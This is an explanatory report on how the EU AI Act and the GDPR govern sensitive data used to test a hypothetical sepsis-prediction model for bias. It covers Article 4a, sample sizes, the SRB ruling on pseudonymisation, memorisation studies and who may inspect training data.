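Lawyers have disagreed about how the exception fits with the GDPR. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) treats Article 10(5) as a legal basis for using special categories of data. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) reads the Act as referring to the GDPR's own exemption for substantial public interest, so that the GDPR's other obligations still apply. The European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (February 2025) suggested that the uncertainty might require new legislation or guidance.

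Both sides can draw on the amended text. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR unaffected "without prejudice to" Article 4a, which suggests that Article 4a changes something. But Article 4a's conditions apply "in addition to" the GDPR's provisions.

Recital 9 of the 2026 amendments largely settles the question for Article 9 of the GDPR. The recital, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls Article 4a a "legal basis" and links that article's safeguards to compliance with Article 9(2)(g). Article 4a supplies the EU law that this exception requires, so the company still depends on an Article 9 exception but does not need one besides Article 9(2)(g).

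The processing also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. For a provider, van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to look for bias. The EDPB accepts similar reasoning for online platforms, whose duty to protect minors can be a basis for processing that is necessary and proportionate. But the sepsis company's duty has not started yet, so legitimate interests would be a safer basis for now. Hospital D cannot derive a legal obligation from Article 4a(2). If it is a public hospital, it would probably rely on its public task.

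Article 4a does not oblige hospitals to supply records either, and national restrictions on sharing them, such as Germany's, still apply.

### How many patients does a bias test need?

Suppose the sepsis software catches 85% of cases in the larger ethnic group and 80% in the smaller one. This percentage is the software's sensitivity. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not (the significance level). A standard formula gives the number of patients with sepsis needed in each group:

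n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.85, p₂ is 0.80 and p̄ is their average, 0.825. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The result is (1.053 + 0.451)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 905 patients with sepsis in each group.

If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the tester needs about 45,000 patients from the smaller group to find 905 cases. If that group makes up 10% of all patients, this means about 450,000 patients in total. Larger differences take far fewer:

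| Sensitivity in the two groups | Sepsis cases needed in each group | Patients from the smaller group | Patients in all | Time at a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 80% | 905 | 45,000 | 450,000 | 15 years |
| 85% and 75% | 250 | 12,500 | 125,000 | about 4 years |
| 85% and 70% | 120 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 2 years |

A single hospital could therefore find a very large gap, but probably not one of 5 percentage points. After 15 years, the software, the treatment of sepsis and the patients would all have changed. The hospital could shorten the test by using every case from the larger group instead of only 905. It would then need about 480 cases from the smaller group and 240,000 patients in all, which would still take eight years. A hospital that found no significant difference after one year, with only 60 cases from the smaller group, could not conclude that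 the software was fair.

The calculation also helps the company meet the strict necessity requirement. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have sepsis, so the company does not need 450,000 records. The hospitals could search their own systems and supply only the 1,810 sepsis cases. If the company also wanted to compare false alarms, it would need some patients without sepsis, but not all of them. Van Bekkum recommends using this kind of calculation, a power analysis, to find the smallest adequate sample.

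Fifteen hospitals of this size could together collect enough patients in a year. The condition on other parties makes pooling their records under Article 4a risky, but each hospital could run the same test and share four numbers: the sepsis cases in each group and how many of them the software caught. The hospitals would have to define sepsis and ethnicity the same way. Counts from very small groups might reveal something about individual patients.

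### Who counts as an "other party"?

Under Article 4a(1)(d), the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The AI Act does not define "other parties". The GDPR defines a similar term, "third party", which excludes the controller, its processors and people working under their direct authority. If the two terms mean the same thing, the company can use a cloud host or another contractor that acts on its instructions. On a literal reading, "other parties" means everyone except the company, including those contractors.

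*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) takes a cautious approach. Its compliance questions for providers include whether they have verified that cloud storage, hosting and testing environments do not allow external access or transfer. A provider could still use cloud hosting, but would have to make sure that the host's staff could not read the data.

Data-protection authorities have the clearest case for access, because the GDPR entitles them to the personal data they need for their tasks and Article 4a leaves those powers in place. The EDPB and EDPS expect them to be the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a, which would be difficult without access to the data. The same reasoning probably applies to market surveillance authorities, which have inspection powers under the AI Act.

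A notified body is literally an "other party", since it must be independent of the company. But the amended Article 43(3) makes the AI Act's rules on examining data sets part of the assessment of medical devices. It would be strange if the Act required the company to test for bias and then prevented the notified body from checking the test. Condition (d) is therefore better read as allowing access that the Act provides for. A careful notified body would still examine the data on the company's system and take no copy. Until the Commission or a court confirms this reading, some companies may offer only summary figures.

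An auditor hired by the company could qualify as a processor if it follows the company's instructions. Condition (c), which allows access for authorised people bound by confidentiality, supports this. An auditor that decides independently which patients and questions to examine is more likely to be a controller, and so an "other party" on either reading. The condition on other parties therefore favours less independent auditors.

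A university or patient group that asks to see the data is clearly an other party, and nothing in Article 4a gives it access.

The condition also limits what customers can share with the company. If hospital D finds that the software misses more cases in one group, it cannot rely on Article 4a to send the company those patients' records, including their ethnicity. It can send the percentages and describe the pattern. However, the company may need the records to find the cause, and would then have to look for the same pattern in other data or find another legal route.

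### Could an outsider repeat the test?

Once the company deletes the data, nobody can repeat its test on its own copy. It is not entirely clear when the company must delete the data. If it retrains its model to remove a bias, it has to test the new version to know whether the correction worked, so "corrected" should include that second test. If it finds no bias, only the retention period limits how long it may keep the data.

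The company can keep its code, its rules for selecting patients, and the totals. If the totals show that the software caught 769 of 905 cases in one group and 724 of 905 in the other, an auditor can recalculate both percentages and rerun the significance test. But the auditor cannot check whether the company wrongly excluded difficult cases or assigned patients to the wrong group.

The hospitals may still have the original records, which they keep for patient care. A university with its own legal ground, such as the research exception in Article 9(2)(j), could use the company's selection rules to gather the same patients' records again. It could then come close to reproducing the bias test, as long as the hospitals had recorded ethnicity and had not corrected or deleted the records since. Many European hospitals do not routinely record ethnicity. If the company had asked patients for it only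 for the test, their answers would be gone.

To keep the data for future auditors under another exception, the company would need a separate ground and purpose from the beginning. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* concludes that a company would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then used them for something else. Keeping data so that others can check the same test is much closer to the original purpose, but the deletion rule makes no exception for it.

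For most outsiders, the realistic alternative is a new test on different patients. It could show whether the software is biased now, but not whether the company's original result was correct.

### How much access should there be?

One argument for wider access is that nobody can measure a difference between groups without knowing who is in them. *Fairness versus Privacy* adds that even methods designed to use less sensitive data must be developed and validated on real sensitive data, or research on them remains hypothetical. The sample-size figures also support wider access, because a rule that keeps each organisation's data separate works worst for small groups, which are the hardest to test.

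The privacy objections are also substantial. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that merely storing sensitive data carries risks, including leaks and stigmatisation, and that organisations could abuse an exception. Having the data also does not guarantee a fair system, because techniques for correcting bias are still immature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that the conditions contain vague terms and let providers interpret much of them, which providers could do in their own interest.

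Ethnicity is also difficult to record accurately. Van Bekkum notes that its meaning varies between countries, and that scholars disagree about whether people should choose their own category or an organisation should assign one by fixed criteria. A test that combined data from hospitals in several countries might put similar patients in different groups. The company could then get an unreliable result even after storing sensitive data on thousands of people.

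These objections support strict limits on collecting and copying the data. They are less persuasive against letting an independent auditor run a test on the company's own system, seeing the results but taking no records away. Keeping the data for a short, fixed period after each test would also give the auditor time to do this, but it would somewhat prolong the risk of a leak. Article 4a does not clearly allow either arrangement. The joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB, which Roccia expects to cover bias detection, would be a good place to address both.

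## Are pseudonymised records and trained models still personal data?

Most of the restrictions described so far apply only to personal data. If the sepsis company's records were anonymous, it would need no exception under Article 9 of the GDPR and could keep them for a later auditor. If the weights of the company's model (the numbers it learned in training) still contain information about identifiable patients, giving a university a copy of the model means disclosing health data.

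Whether pseudonymised records are still personal data depends on who has them. For a trained model, it depends on the model's design, its training and who can use it.

### The test for identifiability

A medical record relates to the patient, so whether it is personal data usually depends on whether the patient is identifiable. The test in Recital 26 of the GDPR covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person to identify someone.

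In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB explains that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. For data to be anonymous, the probability of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero. It may be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is against the law.

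The Board interprets these limits cautiously. A contractual promise is not the same as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. Lack of motive is weak evidence, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. A recipient who lacks the necessary skills may be able to hire someone who has them. The Board also expects AI agents to make it easier to search for and combine information, so a file that is anonymous today may not remain so.

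### EDPS v SRB

The leading case arose after the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution in 2017. The SRB then commissioned the advisory firm Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have been treated better in normal insolvency proceedings (Chiara, 2025).

The SRB invited those people to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation and sent some of the comments to Deloitte. According to Datenschutz-Notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to the people who wrote them. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled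 its decision.

The Court of Justice ruled on the appeal on 4 September 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (CJEU, 2025), the comments related to their authors because an opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it. However, pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, since pseudonymisation can effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying the authors.

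The SRB still had to tell commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The duty to inform people about recipients is part of the relationship between them and the controller. The Court therefore assessed identifiability from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the comments, when the SRB could identify the commenters.

The operative part of *Case C-413/23 P* (CJEU, 2025) sets aside the General Court's judgment and sends the case back to it. The Court did not decide that the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR, and the EDPB applies the ruling to both.

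### A hospital that sends coded records

Suppose hospital A sends 60,000 coded admissions to a university team that wants to check the sepsis model. The hospital keeps the key, so the records remain personal data for the hospital. If the team decides for itself what to study and how, whether the records are personal data for the team depends on whether it could identify the patients. If the team only carries out an analysis on the hospital's instructions, it is a processor, and the EDPB applies the hospital's perspective to both, so the records are personal data for the team too. An independent team that could not identify the patients can therefore be outside the GDPR, while a contractor with the same file is still covered.

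The team has a good argument that the records are anonymous if it works at a separate institution, cannot reach the hospital's systems, and receives no free-text notes or exact dates. The argument is much weaker if the university also runs a clinic that treated some of the same patients, because staff could match blood results across the two sets of records. One recognisable patient can make the whole file personal data, unless the team handles that patient's record separately.

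If the team is reasonably likely to give the file to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the Board treats the records as personal data for that transfer and for the new recipient. The records also become personal data, indirectly, for the team. A team that relies on anonymity therefore cannot simply upload the file to a public archive when a journal asks for the data. SRB is much more useful for a private check between two organisations than for open publication.

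If the records are anonymous for the team, it has no GDPR duties for them and could keep them for ten years to repeat its analysis. Hospital A still has most of its own duties:

- It needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception for preparing and sending the records. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) argues that the recipient's inability to identify anyone should count in favour of disclosure, especially if the hospital relies on legitimate interests.
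- It must tell patients who receives their data, unless an exemption applies.
- It must protect the key, send no more than the team needs, and deal with patients' requests about the records it holds.
- It must follow national restrictions. A German hospital, for example, cannot assume that section 6 of the Health Data Use Act allows the transfer merely because the university cannot identify the patients.

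The hospital should also document its assessment of anonymity and repeat it from time to time. If someone stole the key and published it, the team would have to reassess whether the records are personal data in its hands.

### How regulators apply the test

In September 2024 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000. The company sells software that doctors use for appointments, patient files and prescriptions. It had invited some of these doctors to join a panel, collected the panel's patient records in coded form, and supplied them to customers for studies and statistics. The records included year of birth, sex, medical history, diagnoses, prescriptions and test results.

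CNIL rejected Cegedim Santé's view that the data was anonymous. Each patient of a given doctor had a unique code, which let the company add every new consultation to the same patient's history, and CNIL found that re-identification was technically possible. The company should therefore have met the French requirements for health databases, by obtaining authorisation or following a CNIL reference framework. CNIL also penalised it for software that automatically copied patients' reimbursement histories into their files when a doctor viewed those histories.

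CNIL decided the case a year before the SRB ruling, but that ruling might not have helped the company. A recipient's lack of a re-identification key matters less when the records contain years of detailed medical history.

The EDPB's position has changed more. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports the Board's January 2025 view that pseudonymised data remain personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual. That view comes from the consultation version of *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), which the Board was still revising in early 2026. The Board's July 2026 draft on anonymisation applies SRB and is the better guide to its current thinking. The consultation on that draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines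 on anonymisation* (2026).

The July draft sets three criteria for anonymity. No record should have a unique combination of values (No Record Isolation), nobody should be able to match the data with other information about the same person (No Linkage), and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual (No Inference). Data that meet all three are anonymous. If the data fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the controller has to investigate further.

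Hospital records easily fail the first criterion. A hospital with 30,000 admissions a year admits about 82 patients a day. If they were spread evenly over 80 years of age and two sexes (160 combinations), about 60% would be the only person of their age and sex admitted that day. If the records gave only sex, month of admission and a ten-year age band, each group would contain about 156 patients. But a university checking whether the software gives six hours' warning needs the times of the measurements, so it could not use records this vague.

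A controller can assume that anyone who might receive the data has every available means of identification, or it can examine which means each likely recipient could realistically use. The first approach is simpler but may lead the controller to treat anonymous data as personal. The Board illustrates the second with a research institute that holds a table of patients' sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. A relative who knew that a patient was in the table might find the diagnosis, but the institute's staff have never met the patients and have no list of participants. The risk could be much greater if the same table were on a public website.

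### When does a model contain personal data?

A trained model consists of numbers rather than patient files, and in July 2024 the Hamburg data-protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB concluded, however, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities must assess each case.

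Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Both depend on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model on a hospital's internal server has fewer potential attackers than one that anybody can download.

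A developer who claims that a model contains no patient data has to show this with evidence, and a sentence in the manual would not be enough. The Board would look at how the developer selected and reduced the training data, whether the training methods limit the influence of individual records, how well the model resists known attacks, and whether the documentation supports the developer's claims.

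The July guidelines suggest comparing what someone can infer from data produced with and without a particular person's record. Suppose the sepsis model gives a high score to 80-year-olds with a fast pulse and low blood pressure. If it would do so without Mrs Rossi's record, the score comes from a general pattern and reveals nothing about her in particular. But the model would contain information about her if it reproduced her unusual sequence of blood results only because her record was in the training data.

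The consequences of unlawful training also depend on whether the model is anonymous. Suppose the sepsis company trained its model on hospital A's records without a valid legal ground. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, so the original breach does not make that operation unlawful. Hospital D would still need its own legal ground for running the software on current patients' data.

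If the model contains personal data, the company's continued use of it may be unlawful too. The Board would examine whether development and use have separate purposes and how the original breach affects the later processing. Hospital D would have to make appropriate checks before using the model, such as asking where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach.

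In any of these cases, the authority can fine the company for the original training or order it to delete the unlawfully processed data. In some circumstances, it can also order the company to delete the model. Without these powers, a company could break the law during training and keep all the benefits by showing that the resulting model was anonymous. However, if the model were deleted, patients could no longer benefit from it and auditors could no longer examine it.

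### Memorisation and membership inference

A model memorises a record if it retains details of that record instead of only a general pattern. Memorisation tends to be worse when a model is large relative to its training data, is trained on the same records many times, or learns from unusual cases. It also depends on the type of model. A formula with 60 coefficients fitted to 200,000 admissions can retain little about any one patient, while a nearest-neighbour model stores its training records and looks them up to make predictions.

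Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, usually by exploiting slight differences in how a model behaves on records it was trained on. If it succeeded for a patient in the sepsis data, it would reveal little beyond a stay at one of three hospitals, but for a model trained only on patients at an HIV clinic, it would reveal a diagnosis.

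One measure of success is the share of real members that the attack correctly flags minus the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Guessing gives zero on average. The measure can hide important differences, though. Suppose 1% of the people tested were in the training data:

| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Difference | Flagged people who really were members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 50% | 7 points | 1.1% |
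| 7.1% | 0.1% | 7 points | about 42% |

Two attacks that try to identify whose records were used to train a model can have similar average success but pose different risks. One may reveal almost nothing about anyone, while the other misses most of the people in the training data but gives fairly strong evidence about the few it flags. A company that reports only average success could therefore overlook a serious risk to a small number of patients.

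### Evidence from clinical models

The strongest evidence of memorisation comes from models that generate images. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Dar and colleagues trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray scans and used another model to search the output for copies of real patients' scans. The generators had memorised about 37% of the training scans, and about 69% of the synthetic scans were copies. More training data and smaller models reduced memorisation, while excessive training increased it. A copied scan has no name on it, but someone with another scan of the same patient might be able to match the two, so hospitals should not assume that synthetic images are anonymous.

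Language models can memorise clinical text too. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li et al., 2025) examined models trained further on medical literature, medical exam questions and more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The study found memorisation in every setting. After being adapted to new tasks, models retained up to 87% of the content they had memorised during an earlier stage of medical training. Some of that content was useful medical knowledge, so the figure does not measure leakage of patient data.

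Other results are more reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on notes from an intensive-care database in Boston. They first filled the gaps left by de-identification with invented names. Simple methods could not meaningfully link a patient's name to their conditions from the model. They warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. Today's models are also much larger.

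Two studies measured membership inference. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021) tested clinical versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2 and found leakage of up to 7%, with less from the smaller models. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri and colleagues, 2017) is closer to the sepsis software because it included a model that predicted patients' main procedure from Texas hospital records. Half of the tested records came from the training data, as did about 66% of those the attack flagged. The model was about 67% accurate on its training records but only 52% accurate on new ones. A large gap like this is a warning sign, but a small gap does not prove that unusual patients are safe.

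The harm also depends on what an attacker needs to know beforehand. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) developed tests for models trained on coded hospital records and applied them to a publicly available one. The tests distinguish general medical prediction from harmful memorisation, with a particular focus on vulnerable groups. If an attacker must already have a dozen dated blood results from a patient to learn one more, the model adds little risk. Revealing a psychiatric diagnosis to someone who knows only the patient's age and sex would be much worse.

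These studies do not give a general leakage rate for clinical AI. The 37% figure comes from image generators that learned to produce scans, so it is almost no guide to leakage from the sepsis software, which produces a single score. The company would have to test its own model, including on patients with rare conditions.

### The proposal to change the definition

The Commission's GDPR amendment proposal would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under the first, as quoted by Privacy World, information is not necessarily personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person". Under the second, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Under the third, information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify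 the person.

The first two sentences are close to SRB. The third goes further, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* suggests that it is meant to avoid a "knock-on" effect on the sender. If the university team could not identify hospital A's patients, it might be able to pass the file to an organisation that could identify them, without the file becoming personal data for the team. The new recipient would still have to comply with the GDPR. Kennedys also notes that the proposal leaves open how to treat a processor that cannot identify anyone but works for a controller that can.

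The EDPB and EDPS objected to the Digital Omnibus's revised definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they wanted the definition to state what personal data is rather than what it is not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data are no longer personal, since this would affect the scope of data-protection law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

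Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, objects that large amounts of advertising data would formally become non-personal and could then pass through data brokers to hostile users. Coded health records could similarly pass through several organisations that cannot identify anyone to one that can. This is a good reason to reject the third sentence, but a weaker reason to reject the other two.

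The Council's compromise of February 2026 removed the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymisation. EDRi welcomed this, but the D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 member states, called it "not a good idea" and argued that it undermined an important aim of the package.

In April the Council's presidency offered a partial substitute, a new Article 29a, described in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). The article would move parts of the identifiability test from the GDPR's recitals into its main text. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying someone. The opinion would not bind hospitals or national authorities directly, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

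The Council's final position of 21 October keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the result as a "relative definition". This is consistent with keeping the current definition, because the Court already interprets it as depending on who has the data. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the law changes, the existing text and the SRB judgment continue to apply.

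### What may be published?

For the sepsis study, the position under current law is roughly this:

| Material | Open publication | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | usually possible | patient data left in examples, comments or saved output |
| Summary statistics | usually possible | small groups, and tables that reveal more when combined |
| Model weights | depends on the model | memorisation, stored records and resistance to attacks |
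| Patient-level records | rarely possible | whether anyone in the world could realistically identify a patient |

The code for cleaning records and training the model normally contains no personal data. Analysts' notebooks are riskier, because they often save the first few rows of a table along with the code. Code could also contain personal data if a rule excludes one patient by number or a comment describes an unusual case. Data protection is seldom a good reason for the company to keep its code secret, though it may have commercial reasons to do so.

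Overall accuracy, or the number of sepsis cases in a large group, should be safe to publish. Detailed tables are riskier. Suppose one table shows 12 deaths from sepsis among patients over 90, and another shows 11 after excluding the only patient with a rare blood disorder. Subtracting one from the other reveals that this patient died of sepsis. The GDPR does not generally protect the dead, but the same subtraction could reveal a living patient's diagnosis. Combining small groups reduces the risk but removes the detail needed to find bias against them.

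The company could probably publish a simple regression model fitted to 200,000 admissions after checking for variables that apply to only one or two patients. It should not publish a language model trained on clinical notes, or an image generator, without much more extensive tests. Training methods such as differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record, can strengthen the case for release. If doubts remain, the company could let hospital D run the model without giving the hospital the weights, although repeated queries can also reveal information.

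Patient-level records with detailed times and blood results are the hardest to publish, because anyone with other information about the patients could then examine the records. Removing enough detail to make them anonymous may also make them useless for reproducing the study. Synthetic records can be used to test whether the code runs, provided the generator has not copied real patients, but they cannot confirm the published 80% figure.

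## Who may inspect the data behind a clinical model?

Companies can rarely publish detailed patient records, so checks on a clinical model depend mainly on who has a legal right to see the data behind it. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities will be able to demand the training and test data. Data-protection authorities can already do so if the data are personal. Hospitals that buy the model, patients and independent researchers have no such right. The Act also does not clearly require a company to keep the data, so an authority that investigates years later may find only a description of them.

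### Notified bodies

The amended Article 43(3), in the text from the Future of Life Institute, adds several points of Annex VII to the assessment that a medical device undergoes under device law. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, those points give the notified body access in stages:

- **Point 4.3:** The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it has full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a secure remote connection.
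- **Point 4.4:** It can require more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it carries out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- **Point 4.5:** It can examine the trained model and its parameters if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons, and trade-secret law still applies.

Suppose the notified body doubts when nurses at hospital B actually took the temperatures they recorded. It could look at the records, ask the sepsis company to recalculate the six-hour warning without hospital B's data, and then repeat the test itself. Point 4.5 should not prevent this, because running the software on test records does not require access to its parameters.

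If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the model before applying again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and can enter the premises where the company designs and tests its software.

The rules on these audits have a small gap. Point 5.3 allows additional tests of systems with an AI Act certificate, but a device assessed under the MDR receives an MDR certificate instead. The power to run these tests should probably still cover such devices, because Article 43(3) expressly applies point 5 to them.

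The qualification "where relevant" gives the notified body considerable discretion. It could approve the sepsis software after reading the documentation, without opening any patient records.

### Public authorities

The market surveillance authority for the sepsis software will normally be the national authority that already supervises medical devices. Article 74(12) entitles it to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and as far as its tasks require. It can also request the logs the company controls. Under general market-surveillance law, it can make unannounced inspections and reverse-engineer a copy of the product.

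Article 74(13) gives the authority access to source code only on a reasoned request and under two conditions. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system complies, and checks based on the data and documentation must have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. This sequence protects trade secrets better than patients' privacy, because the authority may have to go through thousands of patients' records before it can ask for the code.

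These powers will generally not cover versions that were on the market before 2 August 2028 and have not changed significantly since. For those, the authority would have to rely on its powers under the MDR.

Article 77 concerns public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as a national equality body. Before the 2026 amendments, it covered only Annex III systems. The Future of Life Institute's text no longer contains that limit, so an equality body could now investigate whether the sepsis software discriminates against an ethnic group. It requests the material from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company or hospital if necessary.

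It is less certain that the equality body could see patient records. Article 77 refers to "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act, while Article 74(12) mentions documentation and data sets separately. The company could therefore argue that Article 77 excludes data sets. If the documentation is not enough, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. For a question about discrimination, a well-designed test on new patients might be more useful than the training data.

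Article 58 of the GDPR gives data-protection authorities their own powers to obtain all the personal data and information they need, carry out audits, and enter premises. They can use these powers before a product is on the market, so they could inspect the sepsis company while it was still training its first model. They would check whether the company handles the data lawfully, for example whether it has kept records for too long, but would not normally assess whether the software gives enough warning of sepsis.

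### Hospitals, patients and the public

Hospital D receives instructions for use, not data. Under Article 13, these must describe the training, validation and testing data "when appropriate". In *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026), 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers matched questions about medical AI to the 12 kinds of information in such instructions. One question was which patients the tests had underrepresented. The study found that people could have difficulty locating some of the information and that priorities differed between groups, so even complete instructions may be hard to use.

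The hospital can gain more access by becoming a provider itself. If it retrains the software on its own patients' data and this amounts to a substantial modification, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original company to supply the necessary documentation, explain known failures, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. This does not expressly include the original patient records. The hospital would also take on all the provider's duties, a heavy burden relative to the access it gains.

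Under the GDPR, patients can request only their own data. A former patient of hospital A might not get even that from the sepsis company, because the company may be unable to tell which coded record is theirs. The right to an explanation, where it applies, covers a decision and not the training data. A patient who sues over an injury may get access to more, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

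One of the two public databases is the AI Act's, set up under Article 71, which covers Annex III systems. Anyone will be able to look up the ambulance dispatch tool and find its purpose, a basic description of its inputs and operating logic, and its instructions for use. A public ambulance service must add summaries of its impact assessments. The sepsis device will not appear there, because it is high-risk only under Article 6(1).

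Manufacturers register medical devices in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. The EU began making its use mandatory in May 2026, so it should now contain more devices than earlier studies found. However, the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. If the sepsis software is in class IIb, the public gets no such summary.

| Who | Training and test data | Other access | When | Main provision |
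|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | yes, where relevant and necessary | documentation, further tests, and model parameters as a last resort | before sale and at later audits | AI Act, Article 43(3) and Annex VII |
| Market surveillance authority | yes, where relevant and necessary | documentation, logs, and source code as a last resort | mainly after sale | AI Act, Articles 21 and 74 |
| Fundamental rights body | unclear | documentation, and a test on request | when its task requires it | AI Act, Article 77 |
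| Data-protection authority | yes, if they are personal data | premises, equipment and records of processing | at any time, including during development | GDPR, Article 58 |
| Hospital | no | instructions for use and the logs it controls | from purchase | AI Act, Articles 13 and 26 |
| Patient | own data only | an explanation in some cases | on request | GDPR, Article 15 |
| Public | no | database entries | after registration | AI Act, Article 71, and the MDR |
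| Independent researcher | no | the same as the public | after registration | none specific to researchers |

### Independent researchers

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to see training or test data. A university team that suspects a fault in the sepsis software can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority may then inspect the data, but it doesn't have to share them with the team.

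Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large search engines and platforms, such as social networks, to give vetted researchers internal data for studying systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator must first approve the request. The AI Act gives researchers no legal route to the data behind a medical device, such as one that warns of sepsis.

Researchers can sometimes take part in an official inspection, because market surveillance authorities may ask for help from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Panel members must keep what they learn confidential, and they work on the authority's questions rather than their own.

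### What inspectors may pass on

Article 78 requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must delete them once they have served their purpose. Authorities therefore cannot archive training data for later researchers.

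An authority can warn people without breaching confidentiality. If it finds that a company's sepsis software misses far more cases in one ethnic group, it can tell hospitals and the authorities in other member states, though it would generally have to leave out patient records and any trade secrets.

A trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company's rules for deciding which patients had sepsis might qualify, especially if doctors spent months checking them. The number of women in the test data would be harder to defend as a trade secret. Article 78 preserves the exceptions in EU trade-secret law, including protection for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

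Article 78 does not cover hospital D's own measurements of how the software performs on its patients, as long as the hospital is not helping an authority apply the Act. The purchase contract might still forbid the hospital from publishing them. A hospital that wants to share such results should settle this before signing the contract.

### Must the data survive?

Under Article 18, the company must keep the technical documentation, its quality-management documents and the notified body's decisions for ten years after the system goes on the market. The MDR has a separate ten-year period, which starts when the last device covered by the declaration of conformity goes on the market. Logs have a minimum retention period of six months, which data-protection law can change.

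Article 18 of the AI Act does not mention the training and test data. Article 17 of the Act requires the company to have procedures for data retention but sets no period, and the GDPR's limit on storing personal data still applies.

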